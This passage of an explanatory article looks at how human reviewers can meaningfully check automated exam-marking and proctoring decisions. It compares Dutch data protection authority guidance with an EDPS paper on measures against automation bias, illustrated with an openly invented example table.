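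An institution can also ask reviewers to record their own mark before the software's mark appears. The reviewer may then change it, and the record shows what effect the software had. Suppose a reviewer does this for 1,000 essays and disagrees substantially with the software about 120 of them. Blind examiners later decide whose mark was better. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Reviewer's first mark was better | Software's mark was better |
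|---|---|---|
| Reviewer kept the first mark | 40 | 15 |
| Reviewer switched to the software's mark | 30 | 35 |

The final mark was the better of the two in 75 of the 120 cases. It would have been the better one in 70 cases if the reviewer had never switched to the software's mark, and in 50 if the software's mark had always been used. The combination did only slightly better than the reviewer alone because switching made the mark worse almost as often as it made it better. An institution could not have discovered this from the final marks alone.

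There is limited evidence that reviewers make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the algorithm's result. The EDPS says this order "can help reduce automation bias" and gives the example of radiologists who assess a scan before they see the AI's suggestion, but it leaves auditors to assess whether the order works better for a given system. It also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. That is a good reason to hide the suggestion at first, but the experiment, as described, did not test whether doing so helps. A radiologist could still abandon a correct first opinion after seeing the suggestion.

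The main practical objection to this method is that using it for every script would remove most of the time the software saves. It is better suited to high-stakes decisions and random samples. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests something similar to random sampling, in which reviewers make several decisions without the algorithm's input and the institution compares them with decisions made using the algorithm.

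### The Dutch guidance and the EDPS paper

The Dutch authority published its draft in March 2025. It released the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The final version keeps the draft's four themes of people, technology, process and governance, and includes override rates among the things to monitor. The accompanying press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says the document does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly. The EDPS published its paper in September.

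The draft Dutch guidance helps organisations decide whether human involvement is meaningful enough to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, mostly through questions such as how many cases a reviewer must assess each day and what happens to someone who disagrees with the algorithm. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation and concentrates on whether oversight works. It calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, a harder standard to meet. A review could do well on most of the Dutch questions without reducing errors, although an organisation that followed the draft's advice on testing would have a good chance of discovering this.

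Both recommend more than researchers have tested on anything like exam marking.

| Measure | Dutch draft | EDPS paper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring overrides | A starting point for investigation | Part of an external audit | Cannot separate good overrides from bad ones |
| Planted errors | Recurring "mystery shopping" | Threat Image Projection as an example | In use in airport screening, a very different task |
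| Judging before seeing the output | For some decisions | For auditors to assess | Plausible, with an example from radiology |
| Adding random cases the algorithm did not flag | Recommended to prevent blind trust | Random cases as part of sampling, not to keep reviewers alert | No trial cited |
| More than one reviewer | A team with different expertise | Two people, either in turn or independently | Support from other fields |
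| Training on the system's failures | Reviewers should know its limits | Show reviewers real failures | Some research found less automation bias |
| Explaining the output | Recommended | Useful, but can increase over-reliance | Mixed |

Researchers have tested explanations the most, and the results should make institutions cautious. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In marking, the equivalent would be a short, confident comment that makes a wrong mark look reasonable.

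Mixing random cases into the review queue deserves a trial because it addresses a problem that planted errors do not. A reviewer who sees only exams flagged by proctoring software may start to assume that everyone in the queue probably cheated. If a third of the queue were randomly chosen candidates, and the reviewer did not know which, the reviewer would have less reason to assume this. The institution could also learn how often the reviewer finds "cheating" among candidates the software had not flagged. The drawback is that reviewers would watch the recordings of more innocent candidates.

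The EDPS also describes a proposal to build distrust of reviewers into the system, on the assumption that people make mistakes and have interests of their own. Among other things, institutions would rotate reviewers, test their performance and publish the results. Publishing the results would answer part of Green's objection, because an exam body could no longer reassure the public simply by saying that a human checks the marks.

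Some institutions cannot yet show even that their reviewers intervene meaningfully. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reported that the data protection authority had raised concerns about its automated selection of cases. One concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.
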